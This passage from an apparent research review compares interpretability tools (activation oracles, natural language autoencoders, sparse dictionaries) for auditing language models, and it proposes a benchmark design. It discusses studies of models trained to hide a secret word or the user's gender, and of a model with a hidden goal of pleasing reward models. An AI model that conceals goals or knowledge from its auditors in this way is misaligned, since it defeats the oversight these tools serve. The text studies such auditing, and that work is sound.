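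They then questioned the oracles about models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, a model gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model hid what it had learned about the user's gender, and the oracle did better than the best earlier interpretability method, which used an SAE. The earlier scores came from another team's experiments, so the procedures differed in more than the tool. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model also took fairly little compute, 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The team used it on fine-tuned versions of the model without training it again, which would suit an auditor who has to check many versions of one model.

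An oracle can answer well without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The researcher would then learn nothing they couldn't learn by reading the prompt. This can't explain the secret-word result, since the word wasn't in the prompt, but it makes many other tests hard to interpret.

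A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. It replaces an SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One language model turns an activation vector h into a short text, another turns the text back into a vector ĥ, and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs for three Claude models. After training, the texts explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

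The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model. Claude Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme "rabbit" in the same couplet that Anthropic had studied with a CLT. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's text, along with related words, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

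Researchers gave AI agents different tools to investigate a model with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the goal without access to the training data. An SAE did not reliably help, with or without that access. Its features showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them, which was a reward model's biases.

The researchers trained both tools only on general text that never mentioned the invented study of reward models. But the NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the modified model, whose weights already contained information about the study. An auditor could use the same advantage in practice, so the result is relevant to the choice of tool. But it doesn't show that sentences are a better unit of description than features when both start with the same information. The layer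 also mattered, because NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

NLAs also produce false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the general theme of the passage, and that claims which recur on neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that standard training makes the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details.

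Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem with NLAs for Qwen3 8B. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used on a maths problem, although reconstruction kept improving. An NLA can reconstruct well by repeating the model's input, which doesn't help an auditor.

The most demanding comparison so far used behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for surprising responses to real prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30.

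The team turned such experiments into claims about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Another agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

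None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for two studied models and for predictors from three companies, and a night of automatic tuning didn't change it. The tools sometimes supplied useful evidence but at other times missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

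The agent in the test could not change the model's activations, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore excluded one of the main uses of neurons and dictionary features, suppressing a unit to see what happens. It also included no neurons. It does show that the success of activation readers on models with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, and that a simple baseline can be very hard to beat.

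### The design of a decisive test

A decisive test would use both planted and natural behaviours. When researchers train models to have hidden behaviours, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, they know the right answers, but the training may leave unusually clear traces. Natural behaviours avoid this problem, and researchers can establish their causes by editing prompts.

For each model, the researchers would prepare neurons and transcoder features from the same MLP blocks. They would split the neurons by sign, keep the same number of active units in both cases and train the transcoders with at least three seeds. A single describer would label everything. The same AI agent would then investigate each model under several conditions, with equal limits on time and the number of calls:

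- with conversation alone
- with semantic search, where the training data is available
- with neurons
- with transcoder features
- with an activation oracle or NLA
- with neurons or features whose labels the researchers have shuffled.

A control with shuffled labels would show whether the agent benefits from information about the model or only from a list of suggestive words. Without this control, researchers might credit a dictionary with a success that occurred because the words prompted the agent to ask more varied questions.

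One part of the test would cover known concepts. The researchers would tell the agent which property to detect, such as harmful intent, but give it few labelled examples, or only examples in which the property always occurs with something else. They would then compare its performance on unfamiliar data with that of a linear probe trained on the same examples. In the other part, the agent would know only that the model might have a problem. In both parts, it would have to name the units it considers responsible and predict how the model's answers would change without them. The researchers would check these predictions in the original model and suppress random units for comparison.

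The test would have to be large. With conversation alone, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 45.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.355 × 0.645 + 0.455 × 0.545) / 0.1² ≈ 374

investigations for each condition, where 7.84 reflects the chosen probability and significance level. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 per tool, so this is feasible. But repeated investigations of the same model aren't independent, and their models had only 14 different behaviours. Adding behaviours would therefore help more than adding attempts.

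The researchers should agree on how to read the outcome before they start. If the test is precise enough to rule out an important difference between neurons and transcoder features, neurons are the better default because they need no extra training. If the features do better by a worthwhile margin with every seed, a laboratory that will reuse its dictionary can justify the cost of training it, and an outside auditor can weigh the margin against the cost of training one for each model. If neither does better than conversation or shuffled labels, the money should go to other auditing tools before anyone spends more on choosing a unit.
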